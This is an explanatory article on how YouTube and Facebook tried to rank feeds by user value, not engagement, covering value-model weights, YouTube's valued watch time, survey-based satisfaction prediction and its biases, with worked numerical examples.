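# How YouTube and Facebook tried to rank for user value instead of engagement

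## How a feed ranks posts and videos

A feed is the list of posts or videos that a platform shows someone who has not searched for anything. Facebook's home page and YouTube's column of suggested videos are both feeds. Software called a recommender system orders the feed separately for each user. Most large platforms rank items mainly by engagement, meaning observable actions on an item, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and minutes watched. YouTube and Facebook each tried to make its ranking better reflect user value, which is what a person gets from an item or a platform by their own considered judgement. YouTube began to factor in predicted answers to satisfaction surveys. In 2018, Facebook adopted a points score that it called meaningful social interactions (MSI).

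Engagement and value often go together, since people who enjoy a video tend to watch it to the end. But people sometimes engage more with a post they value less. For example, a woman smiles at photos of her cousin's new baby and scrolls on without reacting. A few posts later, she spends four minutes writing an angry reply to a stranger's insult about her home town, and she comes back twice to check for answers. Her activity log now contains a long comment and two return visits for the insult but no response to the baby photos, even though the photos are the post she would tell a friend she was glad to have seen.

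In a 2018 note, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the rules allow, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". He called this pattern natural. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) quote the note in *Better Feeds*, the report of an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, and disagree. They argue that a feed that ranks by engagement gives people a reason to make such posts, so the company's own design helps to produce the pattern.

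Server logs don't record users' considered judgements, so platforms use proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for ones that can't be measured directly. Clicks, comments and survey answers are all proxies for value. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a daylong workshop with staff from seven large platforms, distinguishes two kinds of survey. An item-level survey asks about one post or video, for example whether it was worth the user's time. A user-level survey asks about the platform or the user's experience as a whole, for example how YouTube was that day.

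Definitions of engagement vary slightly. Moehring and colleagues count filling in a survey inside the feed as an unusually informative form of engagement. Cunningham and colleagues treat surveys separately because a small share of heavy users produces most of the clicks and comments, whereas a platform typically sends a survey to a random sample of users. The drawback of surveys is that they produce far less data.

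### From candidates to a sorted list

A platform may hold billions of posts, and scoring every one for every user would take far too long. Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes a fast, rough first step, called candidate generation, that narrows them to a few hundred. Facebook's candidates have mostly come from a user's friends and the pages they follow, while on YouTube any video can be a candidate.

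Statistical models then estimate the probability that the user will click, comment on, share or otherwise engage with each candidate. The models learn from records of past behaviour, and Narayanan summarises their logic as predicting engagement from how similar users engaged with similar posts. Users count as similar largely because they have engaged with the same things before. Age, sex and location help when someone has just joined, but matter less as the behavioural record grows.

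That leaves a handful of probabilities per item, and a feed needs a single order. The platform therefore multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts by the total. The formula that does this is the value model. Cunningham and colleagues describe its core as typically a linear combination, and a small version looks like this:

score = w1·P(click) + w2·P(comment) + w3·P(high survey rating)

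P(click) is the estimated probability that this user clicks on this item, and w1 is the number of points the platform's staff have decided a click is worth. The survey term works the same way. Most users never see a survey about most items, so P(high survey rating) is the estimated probability that the user would rate the item highly if asked. YouTube has trained a model to predict such ratings from the survey responses it receives.

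The two posts from the earlier example, with invented probabilities, show how much depends on the weights.

| Item | P(click) | P(comment) | P(high survey rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult about the home town | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Photos of the cousin's baby | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

Suppose a click is worth 1 point, a comment 10 and a high survey rating 0. The insult scores 0.10 + 0.80 = 0.90 and the baby photos score 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22, so the insult ranks first. If the platform raises the value of a high rating to 2 points, the insult scores 1.30 and the baby photos 1.42, so the baby photos rank first. (This happens at any rating weight above 1.7.) If a product team then doubles the comment weight to 20, the insult scores 2.10 and the baby photos 1.52, so the insult ranks first again. The order changed both times because someone changed the weights, while the predictions stayed the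 same.

According to Narayanan, the chance that a user engages with any one recommended post is below 1% on most platforms, and only a little over 5% even on TikTok. Predictions of whether a particular user will engage with a particular post are poor, but they become useful across millions of users and posts.

A working feed adds many terms and adjustments to the toy formula, often hundreds, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Some spread out posts by the same author, which would otherwise fill the screen of anyone who had recently liked one. Others lower the score of items that a separate model classifies as spam or clickbait. The weighted sum is still the core of the ranking, and Twitter published its ranking code and weights in March 2023. Narayanan's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that Twitter multiplied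 each predicted probability by a weight and added the products, with a large weight on negative feedback such as a click on "not interested in this tweet". Twitter also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. A score only matters relative to those of the other items competing for the same screen, so this did not mean two to four times the audience.

The company kept this design after changing its name from Twitter to X. X's engineers announced another code release on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. xAI's *X Algorithm*, which documents that code, describes a feed that draws candidates from accounts the user follows and from the wider platform, predicts engagement with a large neural network, and ranks by a weighted combination of the predictions. Older feeds had no prediction step. Facebook's EdgeRank of 2010 multiplied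 a hand-written estimate of how close the user was to the poster by a weight for the type of item, then divided the result by the item's age. Engineers based the weights on a guess that photos would engage people more than text.

A blended metric is a weighted sum of several proxies. Choosing the weights well is hard even for a company with a simple commercial aim. Cunningham and colleagues found no agreed method for finding the weights that keep the most users over the long run. It would take many large, long experiments, and ordinary usage data are misleading because people who comment a lot differ from other users in ways the data don't record. Workshop participants did share a rule of thumb that actions requiring time, effort or intent predict continued use better than a reflexive tap. The rule is less useful for predicting value to the user, because an angry reply that takes four minutes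 to write requires more effort than most other actions on a feed.

Blended metrics are also subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. Comments may track value fairly well when they don't affect ranking. But once each comment adds ten points to a post's score, everyone who wants an audience has a reason to provoke comments, and comments become a weaker sign of value.

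### Four places where a metric can act as a goal

People often say a platform "maximizes" engagement, watch time, or profit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the word can refer to four different practices.

- The topline objective is a total that the whole company or a large team tries to raise, such as daily active users, revenue, or the share of views that go to content within the rules.
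- The holdback objective is a team's goal over six to twelve months. The company measures it against a holdout, a random group of users whom it keeps on the old system so that the effect of the changes shows up as a difference between groups.
- The launch objective is the set of numbers that decides whether a single new feature ships. The test usually runs for one or two weeks.
- The value function objective is whatever carries weight in the ranking formula itself, such as the predicted probability of a click.

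The claim that Facebook maximizes comments could mean that executives have set a target for the yearly total, that a team's performance review depends on how many more comments its users write than a holdout group without the team's changes, that engineers drop any feature that lowers comments in a two-week test, or only that comments have a large weight in the ranking formula. Each of these can be true without the others. A company might care only about daily users and still weight comments heavily because its analysts believe that people who receive comments come back. An executive who denies that the company maximizes comments and a critic who says it does after seeing the weights can therefore both be right.

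The levels also differ in the time spans they cover. Facebook once gave some users a feed in roughly chronological order, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the time those users spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended. A launch test of one or two weeks would have recorded a modest loss and missed whatever happened later. A feature can also increase clicks for two weeks but wear users out over a year. A company that wants to rank for value has to decide at which of the four levels to account for it. Adding a survey term to the ranking formula has little effect if the company still judges launch tests by clicks alone.

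### Why platforms rank by predicted engagement

Platforms rank by engagement partly for practical reasons. A company may want advertising revenue, or contented users who return next year, but Narayanan points out that neither goal helps it choose which post to show one person at one moment. No one has a good way to trace how that choice affects either goal. Engagement, by contrast, provides feedback on every item within seconds. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) adds that the harder part of giving up engagement is specifying a replacement, because the software needs some metric to optimize.

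Platforms also have a commercial reason to rank by engagement. More clicks and views this quarter mean more advertisements sold, as Moehring and colleagues note, and companies reward product teams for short-term gains in use. Showing the newest posts first, the obvious alternative, reduces use considerably. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram moved samples of users to roughly chronological feeds for three months. Time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Twitter had kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers outside the company, found that switching people from a chronological to an algorithmic feed raised their engagement in a seven-week experiment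 on X in 2023.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of ranking by engagement. In the platforms' own experiments, the ordinary feed used many signals besides predicted engagement, including measures of quality, and the chronological versions usually kept some quality filters. The experiments also changed only what a sample of readers saw. People who write posts for a living kept writing for the algorithm that served everyone else, so the experiments did not test what they would have written if their audience had chronological feeds.

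More use is also weak evidence of more value. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the company's algorithm would have shown and the first ten from a chronological feed. Participants rated both sets in random order, including on whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one. On that question, the algorithm's picks scored 0.06 standard deviations higher, a very small margin for a system with such a large effect on how much people use the site. Among political tweets, the algorithm's picks scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones and left readers angrier.

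Milli and colleagues recruited participants through a crowd-work website, and 78% of the participants leaned Democratic, so the exact figures may not apply to all Twitter users. A yes or no given moments after reading a tweet is only a proxy for considered judgement, but it is a closer proxy than a click because the user is answering a question about what they want to see.

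## How YouTube turned viewer ratings into a ranking signal

Until March 2012, YouTube's recommender system favoured videos that people clicked on. It then began to favour videos that kept people watching, and from about 2016 it also used estimates of how satisfied viewers were. Published accounts give different dates for these changes, partly because YouTube explained some of them months after making them.

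### From clicks to watch time

YouTube began building its recommendation system in 2008. At the time, the site ranked videos by popularity and put the most popular ones on a single trending page, so someone who mostly watched cooking videos saw the latest sports and music. Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's vice-president of engineering, recalled in a September 2021 post on the YouTube blog that few people watched the trending videos. Most viewing came from searches and from links that people shared elsewhere.

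By early 2012 YouTube's recommendations depended mainly on clicks. A video got credit when its title and thumbnail (the small picture that advertises it) persuaded someone to click, even if that person regretted it seconds later. Goodrow gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights. The fan clicks on a promising thumbnail, finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match, tries another video with the same result, and reaches the real footage only after several attempts.

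In March 2012, YouTube told video makers in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) that time watched would become the leading indicator for suggesting videos the following week, though clicks would still count. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) dates the switch to the middle of that month. YouTube published a longer explanation, *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), on September 6. By then, it had also changed its search results.

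Daily views immediately fell by about 20%. Goodrow told Businessworld that this was scary, because the whole company had worked to raise views and was now cutting them on purpose. YouTube said that total viewing time rose immediately. If views fell by 20% while total viewing time rose, the average view became more than 25% longer. The reported figures come from YouTube, which did not publish the underlying data with them.

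The "watch time" that YouTube described in its September post included time spent on later videos as well as the first one. The system favoured videos that increased the time a viewer would spend on the site, so a three-minute video that leads to an hour of further viewing can rank above a twenty-minute video after which the viewer closes the page.

The company justified its new target, watch time, with the assumption that if "viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier". Goodrow told WNYC Studios that a camera salesperson can tell customers which camera sells best, but would give better advice if earlier buyers came back to report how much they liked theirs. This comparison suits a survey better than watch time, which measures how long people use something, because people use some things for a long time without liking them much.

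Total hours also became a goal for the whole company. In February 2026, a lawyer questioned Goodrow in a Los Angeles court about YouTube's "big, hairy, audacious goal" of more than a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016. The lawyer's client, a 20-year-old Californian, had sued Meta and YouTube over harm to her mental health. According to *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value, not addiction*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, the lawyer showed Goodrow company documents indicating that engagement was a priority. Goodrow replied that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" and aims to give people the most value.

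The target for daily hours means that YouTube was still trying to increase total viewing hours up to the year it says it turned to satisfaction. But the target was an overall goal, so it doesn't settle what the ranking formula contained.

### When satisfaction entered the system

Jim McFadden, a software engineer at YouTube since 2011, watched a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace and thought it was very good, but noticed that "there's nothing really in our data about how much I like this". He also worried that many people felt they had wasted their evenings on sports highlights, comedy clips and makeup tutorials. He told this story to Reuters in late 2017, in an article that Arab News carried.

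Reuters reported that a new YouTube feature, in use since January 2017, used survey answers to predict which videos people would rank among the best they had watched recently, and promoted those videos. YouTube also gave less weight to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because people use them with different intentions.

In *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019), a YouTube spokeswoman gave an earlier date, saying the company had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it gauged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. The two dates could both be correct if a broad change began in 2016 and the survey-based feature followed in January 2017, but neither the spokeswoman nor the engineers described the order of events.

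Watch time remained a target after both dates. Reuters wrote in late 2017 that YouTube's chief goal was still to maximize viewing time. By then, recommendations accounted for 70% of viewing time, up from 40% in early 2014.

In April 2019, Bergen and Shaw reported that YouTube had introduced two new internal metrics over the previous two years, citing people familiar with the company's plans who asked not to be named. One metric was the total time people spent on the site, including time reading and posting comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify viewing that did more than keep people on their phones. According to the same people, the metrics affected search results, advertising and payments to video makers as well as recommendations, though YouTube had not settled how to calculate quality watch time. The company declined to comment on either metric and did not say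 whether it had abandoned watch time.

The term "valued watch time" comes from Goodrow's 2021 post on the YouTube blog, which defines it exactly. It may well be a different measure from quality watch time rather than a finished version of it. Goodrow doesn't mention the older name, and Bergen and Shaw describe a company trying to identify "quality" and "responsible" videos with a mixture of software and staff, whereas valued watch time depends on what viewers say about a video.

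### What the survey asks and what counts

YouTube surveys users about individual videos. In 2017, it was surveying nearly 10% of its users, according to a Reuters article in Arab News. One version of the survey asked whether a video from the past week was "one of the best", "great", "about average", "poor" or "one of the worst".

Google researchers have described how such a survey chooses people and videos. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, write about a large commercial platform that they don't name, so applying their figures to YouTube is an inference. Their platform shows surveys uniformly to all users. Each survey picks a video or other item from the user's recent history and asks how satisfying it was. About 2% of the surveys get an answer, and the platform ends up with roughly one answer for every few thousand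 clicks, views and other recorded actions. Asking more often would interrupt people who came to watch something. (Reuters' 10% appears to count the people YouTube asks, while the 2% counts the surveys that people complete.)

In the version Goodrow describes, viewers rate a video from one to five stars. YouTube then asks those who gave one or two stars why they rated it so low, and those who gave four or five what made it good, for example whether it was inspirational or meaningful. Goodrow mentions no follow-up for three stars, and he doesn't say whether the answers affect ranking or only help staff understand the ratings.

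YouTube then applies a cut-off:

valued watch time = minutes watched, if the rating is four or five stars; otherwise 0

Twenty minutes of watching count as twenty valued minutes if the viewer gives the video four or five stars, and as zero if the viewer gives it three or fewer. Raising a rating from three stars to four therefore adds all twenty minutes to the metric, while raising it from one to three adds nothing.

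The cut-off also treats divisive and mediocre videos differently. Suppose half the viewers of one video give it five stars and the other half give it one, while every viewer of another video gives it three. Both videos average three stars. If everyone watches for ten minutes, the divisive video averages five valued minutes per viewer and the mediocre one gets none. A personalized ranking system can use this difference by showing the divisive video only to the people who would love it, if it can identify them.

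### Predicting the answers people don't give

To fill in the ratings that viewers never give, YouTube relies on the prediction model mentioned earlier. Statisticians call this kind of filling-in imputation.

Christakopoulou and colleagues describe one way to build such a model. They train a main network on the platform's abundant behaviour records. It turns each user's viewing history, along with details such as the time of day and device type, into a list of numbers that represents the user's current interests. Each item has its own list of numbers. They train a small additional network on the rare survey responses to predict the user's survey rating of an item from both lists.

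The additional network uses what the larger one has learned about people and items, which it could not have learned from so few ratings. The researchers also prevent the additional network from changing the shared lists of numbers, so a few survey answers can't disturb the part of the system that learns from everything else.

To see whether behaviour could replace the survey, the researchers compared users' ratings with the share of each item they finished, across more than two million interactions that had a survey answer. The median share was higher for higher ratings. But the share varied widely within each rating, and people who had finished the same share of an item often reported quite different levels of satisfaction. Finishing a video is therefore evidence of satisfaction, but not enough to replace the survey.

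To test the predictions, YouTube keeps some survey answers out of the training data and compares them with what the model predicts for the same viewers and videos. Suppose the model predicts a 60% chance of four or five stars for each of 200 held-back answers. If about 120 of them turn out to be four or five stars, the predictions for that group are accurate, but if only 70 do, the predictions are too high. Goodrow writes that the company runs this comparison continually, but he gives no accuracy figures. The test covers only people who answer surveys, and they may differ from the large majority who don't.

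### How the predictions enter the ranking

The clearest account of how YouTube has combined predicted satisfaction with predicted engagement is *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019), which Google engineers presented that September. The paper describes the system that fills the list of suggestions beside a video. The system's candidates include videos on the same topic and videos that people often watch together with the current one. The ranking model then makes several predictions about each candidate.

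The engineers sort these predictions into two groups. Engagement objectives include the probability of a click and the amount of time the viewer will spend. Satisfaction objectives include the probability that the viewer will click "like" or dismiss the video, and the rating that the viewer would give. The model predicts the rating as a number on a scale. It does not have to use the four-star cut-off, which may therefore belong only to the metric that staff use to judge results. (In the broader sense used earlier, a like is engagement too.)

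Training one network to make all these predictions is a problem because what helps to predict clicks may not help to predict ratings. Zhao and colleagues divided part of the network into several smaller ones, called experts, and let each prediction task learn how much to rely on each expert. In live tests on YouTube, a version with eight experts raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and the survey-based satisfaction metric by 3.07%, compared with a simpler network that left this part undivided. Part of the gain came from size alone, since enlarging the simpler network until it needed as much computation as the eight-expert version raised the two metrics by 0.1% and 1.89%.

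These results show that YouTube could improve time spent and survey ratings together by predicting both more accurately. Every version in the test already included satisfaction, so the results don't show what adding it did to the ranking. They do show that predicted ratings helped order the videos, and that engineers checked actual ratings, among other metrics, when they tested a new model. In the previous section's terms, satisfaction was part of both the value function objective and the launch objective.

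The engineers turn the predictions into one score by what they call weighted multiplication. They tuned the weights by hand, looking for the best results on both engagement and satisfaction, and published neither the weights nor the exact formula. A simple formula of this type would be:

score = (predicted minutes)^a × (predicted satisfaction)^b

Here a and b are the weights. In a sum like the one in the previous section, a very high predicted watch time can make up for a satisfaction score near zero. This is harder in a product, because multiplying by a number near zero lowers the whole score.

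Zhao and colleagues also dealt with a flaw in the engagement data. People tend to click whatever is at the top of a list, so clicks partly reflect how the system ordered the list. The engineers added a small side network that learns how much position contributes to a click, and they left out that contribution when ranking new videos. This raised their engagement metric by 0.24%. Survey answers avoid some of this problem because viewers judge a video after watching it, but the system still chose which videos they could judge.

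Christakopoulou and colleagues used predicted satisfaction earlier in the process, in the software that proposes candidates. They trained it with reinforcement learning, in which software receives a number, called a reward, after each action (here, recommending an item) and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. If the reward is based only on engagement, the software learns to recommend whatever people engage with. The researchers instead calculated the reward from both recorded engagement and predicted satisfaction, which a platform might add together or multiply.

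Suppose a viewer finishes two ten-minute videos, and the model predicts satisfaction of 0.9 for one and 0.2 for the other. A reward based on minutes alone would be 10 for both, so training would push equally hard towards recommending each. Multiplying minutes by predicted satisfaction gives rewards of 9 and 2, so training would push 4.5 times as hard towards the video the viewer probably liked.

The method also credits a recommendation with part of what happens afterwards:

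total reward = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current item, r₁ is the reward for the next one, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later items count for less. YouTube's 2012 rule also included successive views, but counted only the minutes watched.

In a live experiment, the new reward led the software to propose more items with high satisfaction scores and fewer with low ones, and satisfying experiences rose by a statistically significant amount. Likes also rose, while dislikes and dismissals fell. The changes in likes and dislikes are more persuasive because the reward did not include either measure. Software rewarded for high predicted satisfaction will propose items that score well on it, whether or not people enjoy them more.

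The researchers presented this work at a workshop in 2021, posted the paper publicly in 2022, and published it at a conference in 2025 as *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues). The 2025 version has the same method and the same 2% response rate, so its later date isn't evidence of a new system.

### Why length still pays

Valued watch time still counts minutes, so it favours long videos even when viewers are unlikely to rate them highly. The table uses invented numbers and assumes the viewer watches each video to the end. Expected valued minutes are the video's length multiplied by the chance of a four- or five-star rating. The last column multiplies the length by the square of that chance, which is the formula above with a = 1 and b = 2.

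| Video | Length in minutes | Chance of a high rating | Expected valued minutes | Score with the chance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking tutorial | 12 | 0.9 | 10.8 | 9.7 |
| Recorded talk | 30 | 0.3 | 9.0 | 2.7 |
| Gaming stream | 60 | 0.3 | 18.0 | 5.4 |

Ranking by watch time alone would put the stream first, the talk second and the tutorial last. Valued watch time moves the tutorial above the talk but leaves the stream on top, although the viewer would probably not rate the stream highly. The stream would stay ahead of the tutorial as long as the stream's chance of a high rating was above 0.18. Squaring the chance of a high rating puts the tutorial first, as would any value of b above about 1.5. The choice of b can therefore determine whether the ranking favours a video the viewer would probably like or one that merely lasts longer.

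In practice, long videos could lose some of their advantage because viewers often abandon them, as YouTube pointed out to video makers in 2012. If the viewer left halfway through, the stream would yield only 9 expected valued minutes, fewer than the tutorial. What the viewer watches next could also reduce the advantage. Five twelve-minute tutorials fill the same hour as the stream and yield 54 expected valued minutes, if the viewer keeps watching and likes them all equally. A system would prefer the tutorials if it planned for the whole hour, but not if it scored each video separately.

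In 2021 a video maker asked Goodrow whether it was better for someone to watch half of a five-minute video or three minutes of a ten-minute one. He said it depended on which video the viewer would find more satisfying, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube’s VP Of Engineering Just Answered Creators’ Recommendation Algorithm FAQs*. He added that people tend to be more satisfied when they watch more of a video, but that some are satisfied by a small part of one. He ranked satisfaction second among the system's considerations, after "responsibility", YouTube's word for policies such as showing fewer borderline videos.

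### What YouTube has disclosed since 2025

The papers describe systems that are several years old, and YouTube has since changed at least some of the technology. *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* (Gilmer, Wei and colleagues, 2023) still describes a YouTube model that makes several predictions at once. According to Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube’s Recommendation System Works In 2025* (2025), Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, said in a January 2025 interview that the company had begun using large language models to understand what videos contain. He also said it judged satisfaction from likes, dislikes and survey responses. Click-through rate (the share of people who click on a video recommended to them) and watch time remained important.

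In an interview that YouTube published on September 1, 2026, Beaupré said the system aims for long-term user value, which YouTube judges by whether people return and feel that the platform was worth their time. He said the company doesn't "want to just assume that all time is valuable", since a viewer may sit through a video waiting for a payoff that never comes. He also rejected a single set of weights. According to PPC Land, he explained that the importance of each signal varies between people, between devices, and for the same person at different times. For instance, time spent may matter more on a television, while a like or dislike may be more informative on a phone, where the button is easier to reach. Neither Beaupré nor his interviewer, who also works for YouTube, gave figures to support this account.

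YouTube's official description has become less specific. In January 2022, YouTube explained valued watch time and the four-star cut-off on its website. By June 2026, its *Recommendations* page mentioned "satisfaction surveys" but neither valued watch time nor the cut-off. YouTube may have dropped the metric or simply shortened the page.

YouTube has never published the weights that would show how far it moved away from watch time. Goodrow says the system "doesn't follow a set formula" because it adapts to each viewer. If someone shares every video, including those they rate one or two stars, their shares count for little. A single list of weights would therefore be incomplete, but YouTube could still publish typical values or ranges. Twitter released its weights in 2023, although X left them out of the code it published in January 2026.

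An outsider who knew the weights still could not measure the change. A large weight on predicted satisfaction has little effect if the model predicts nearly the same satisfaction for every candidate video. Suppose a formula multiplies each video's length by its predicted chance of a high rating. If the lengths range from two minutes to sixty, but the chances only range from 0.5 to 0.7, length will decide most of the order. The outsider would also need to know how widely the predictions vary, or see what happened to a holdout group whose recommendations YouTube continued to rank by watch time alone.

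## What survey-based satisfaction fails to measure

YouTube estimates satisfaction from the few viewers who answer a survey, using a model to predict how everyone else would answer. The estimate can be wrong if the people who answer differ from other viewers, the question is poorly worded or the model predicts badly. Even if everyone answered honestly and the model predicted every answer correctly, a misleading video could still score well, because the people it misleads can be very satisfied with it.

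### Who answers

Viewers rarely answer surveys inside a video feed. Li, He and colleagues (2026), nearly all of whom work at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, give figures from a short-video platform in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. The platform shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and viewers click on fewer than 2% of the questionnaires, which leaves less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

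The platform also shows the survey only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so that people judge something they have seen. As a result, a viewer who swipes away from a misleading clip after three seconds usually isn't surveyed.

A low response rate does more harm when the people who answer feel differently from the people who don't. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse et al., 2020) found that in surveys on a large Google system, the response rate rose with the satisfaction score, so the answers make viewers look more satisfied than they are.

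The researchers correct for this with a method called inverse propensity weighting. Each answer gets a weight:

weight = 1 / (estimated probability that this viewer would answer a survey about this item)

An answer from someone who rarely responds to surveys is given more weight because it represents more people who didn't respond.

| Viewers | Surveys shown | Answers | Satisfied answers | Weight per answer |
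|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music fans | 10,000 | 300 | 270 | 33.3 |
| News viewers | 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

Without weights, the satisfied share is 320 of 400 answers, or 80%. With them, each group counts as 10,000 people and the share falls to 70%. The weights apply during the satisfaction model's training. In this example, an error in predicting a news viewer's answer counts three times as much as an equally large error for a music fan.

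To get the probabilities, the researchers added a second output to the satisfaction model that predicts whether the viewer will respond. About 98% of surveys go unanswered, which made responses hard to predict, so they trained that output on equal numbers of answered and unanswered surveys, then scaled its predictions back down to match the true response rate.

A response with a very low predicted probability gets an enormous weight, so a single odd answer could distort the model. To prevent this, the researchers limited the weights to the range between the inverse of the 75th percentile of predicted response rates and the inverse of the 25th. This makes training more stable but leaves some of the bias. If the platform in the example capped weights at 60, the estimate would be 75%, halfway between the uncorrected figure and the corrected one.

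The method reduced prediction errors for viewers and items with low response rates, without increasing them elsewhere. In a live test, ranking with the new predictions reduced dissatisfying experiences overall, and by more among groups of users who rarely answered surveys.

The weights can correct only for differences in the model's input data, such as a viewer's history, the topic of the video and the time of day. Suppose that only 40% of the news viewers in the example were satisfied, but they were 1.5 times as likely to answer as the dissatisfied ones. The platform would still receive 50 satisfied and 50 dissatisfied answers. If it couldn't distinguish the two groups by their records, it would give every answer the same weight of 100, and its estimate for news viewers would stay at 50%.

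Non-response can also mislead a platform that uses surveys to judge a new feature. A launch test randomly assigns users to the old or new version, so the two groups are initially comparable. But *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that the people who answer may not be, since answering is optional. Suppose 20 satisfied and 10 dissatisfied users answer under the old version, for a satisfaction rate of 67%. If the new version annoys people so much that five of the dissatisfied users stop answering, the rate rises to 80%, and the worse version looks better.

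### What the question asks

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can change the answers. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had often seen large differences between answers to whether a post makes the user angry and whether it would make people angry, and between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Researchers sometimes choose the indirect version because people may not want to admit their own reaction.

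Several participants also said it was hard to get star ratings other than four or five on a five-point scale. "Worth your time", for instance, is a low bar, so the answers don't separate a video that was somewhat worth watching from one that was well worth watching.

Valued watch time counts only the minutes of videos rated four or five stars. If viewers rate nearly every video a four or a five, the metric becomes almost the same as watch time.

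YouTube has tried a scale with four positive options out of five: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". People who loved a video can therefore give a different answer from people who mildly enjoyed it. The fourth option is also higher praise than four stars. A viewer who gives a decent recipe video four stars may well call it "good" on the new scale, which is the second option, so a platform that switched from stars to this scale but kept its cut-off at the fourth option would be using a much stricter test.

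The timing of a survey also affects what it measures. YouTube has asked people about videos they watched in the past week. Li and colleagues showed the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the screen during playback, with the options "satisfied", "dissatisfied" and "uncertain". They wanted the viewer's immediate reaction, which they distinguish from longer-term interests and values. Someone watching videos about celebrity quarrels at one in the morning could truthfully tap "satisfied" and regret the evening the next day.

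Li and colleagues checked their questionnaire by comparing the answers with behaviour. People who chose "dissatisfied" engaged less with that video than they usually did, and people who chose "satisfied" engaged more, so the answers were not random. But a platform runs surveys to find the cases where satisfaction and behaviour don't match, and agreement on average is weak evidence that the questionnaire gets those cases right.

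Companies also choose survey wording for reasons that have little to do with what users value. Cunningham and colleagues write that a platform can test questions until it finds an innocuous one whose answers justify a more controversial decision to show certain posts less. According to former Facebook employees, the company chose the wording "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. That may be a sensible way to reduce misinformation, but the users who answered did not know their answers would be used for that purpose.

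### How well the model predicts the answers

One platform at the workshop reported that its survey models' predictions typically had a correlation of around 0.2 with the actual answers, though better results were possible in some cases. A correlation of 0 means the predictions are no help, and 1 means they follow the answers perfectly. At 0.2, the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in the answers. If both predictions and answers follow a bell curve, the model will correctly pick which of two videos gets the higher rating about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

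Some of the shortfall may come from the survey answers. A person may rate the same video differently on different days, and no model can predict that. Weak predictions can still improve a feed on average across millions of views, as they do with clicks. They are much less reliable for one viewer and one video, and a system that always shows the highest-scoring candidates will tend to pick ones whose scores are too high.

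A model's average performance also hides differences between topics and users. Several platforms said the same model performed differently for different users, or on different topics such as cats and politics. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a platform might need to collect extra survey answers where the model is weak.

Li and colleagues show that even very sparse questionnaire answers can be useful. They gave these answers their own small set of parameters in the ranking model, because the far more abundant behaviour data would otherwise outweigh them. In a seven-day live test on two parts of the platform, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one and 0.5% in the other, while dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time also rose by about half a percent in both. The test measured satisfaction with the same questionnaire the system had learned from, so it cannot reveal errors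 in the questionnaire itself.

### Why familiar channels score higher

Some prediction errors are systematic. *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that people tend to give higher ratings to things they already know. A model trained on those ratings predicts higher satisfaction for familiar channels, so the feed shows more of them and becomes repetitive.

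The researchers, who work at Google, correct the predicted rating by dividing it by the average prediction for videos that are equally familiar:

corrected score = predicted rating / average predicted rating at that level of familiarity

Familiarity here includes how often and how recently the viewer has watched or clicked on similar items. When the system uses only a few broad levels of familiarity, it takes the average within each one. For finer measurements, a small neural network learns to predict the average from the familiarity data alone. The ratings in the table are invented.

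| Video | Predicted rating | Average at that familiarity | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New video from a channel the viewer watches every week | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.98 |
| Video from a channel the viewer has never opened | 3.9 | 3.6 | 1.08 |

The video from the weekly channel has the higher predicted rating, but it is slightly worse than the viewer's usual favourites. The other video is unusually promising for an unfamiliar one, so it moves ahead. Corrected scores average 1 at every level of familiarity, so familiar videos no longer have an advantage as a group. The corrected score replaces the original in the ranking formula, which is otherwise unchanged.

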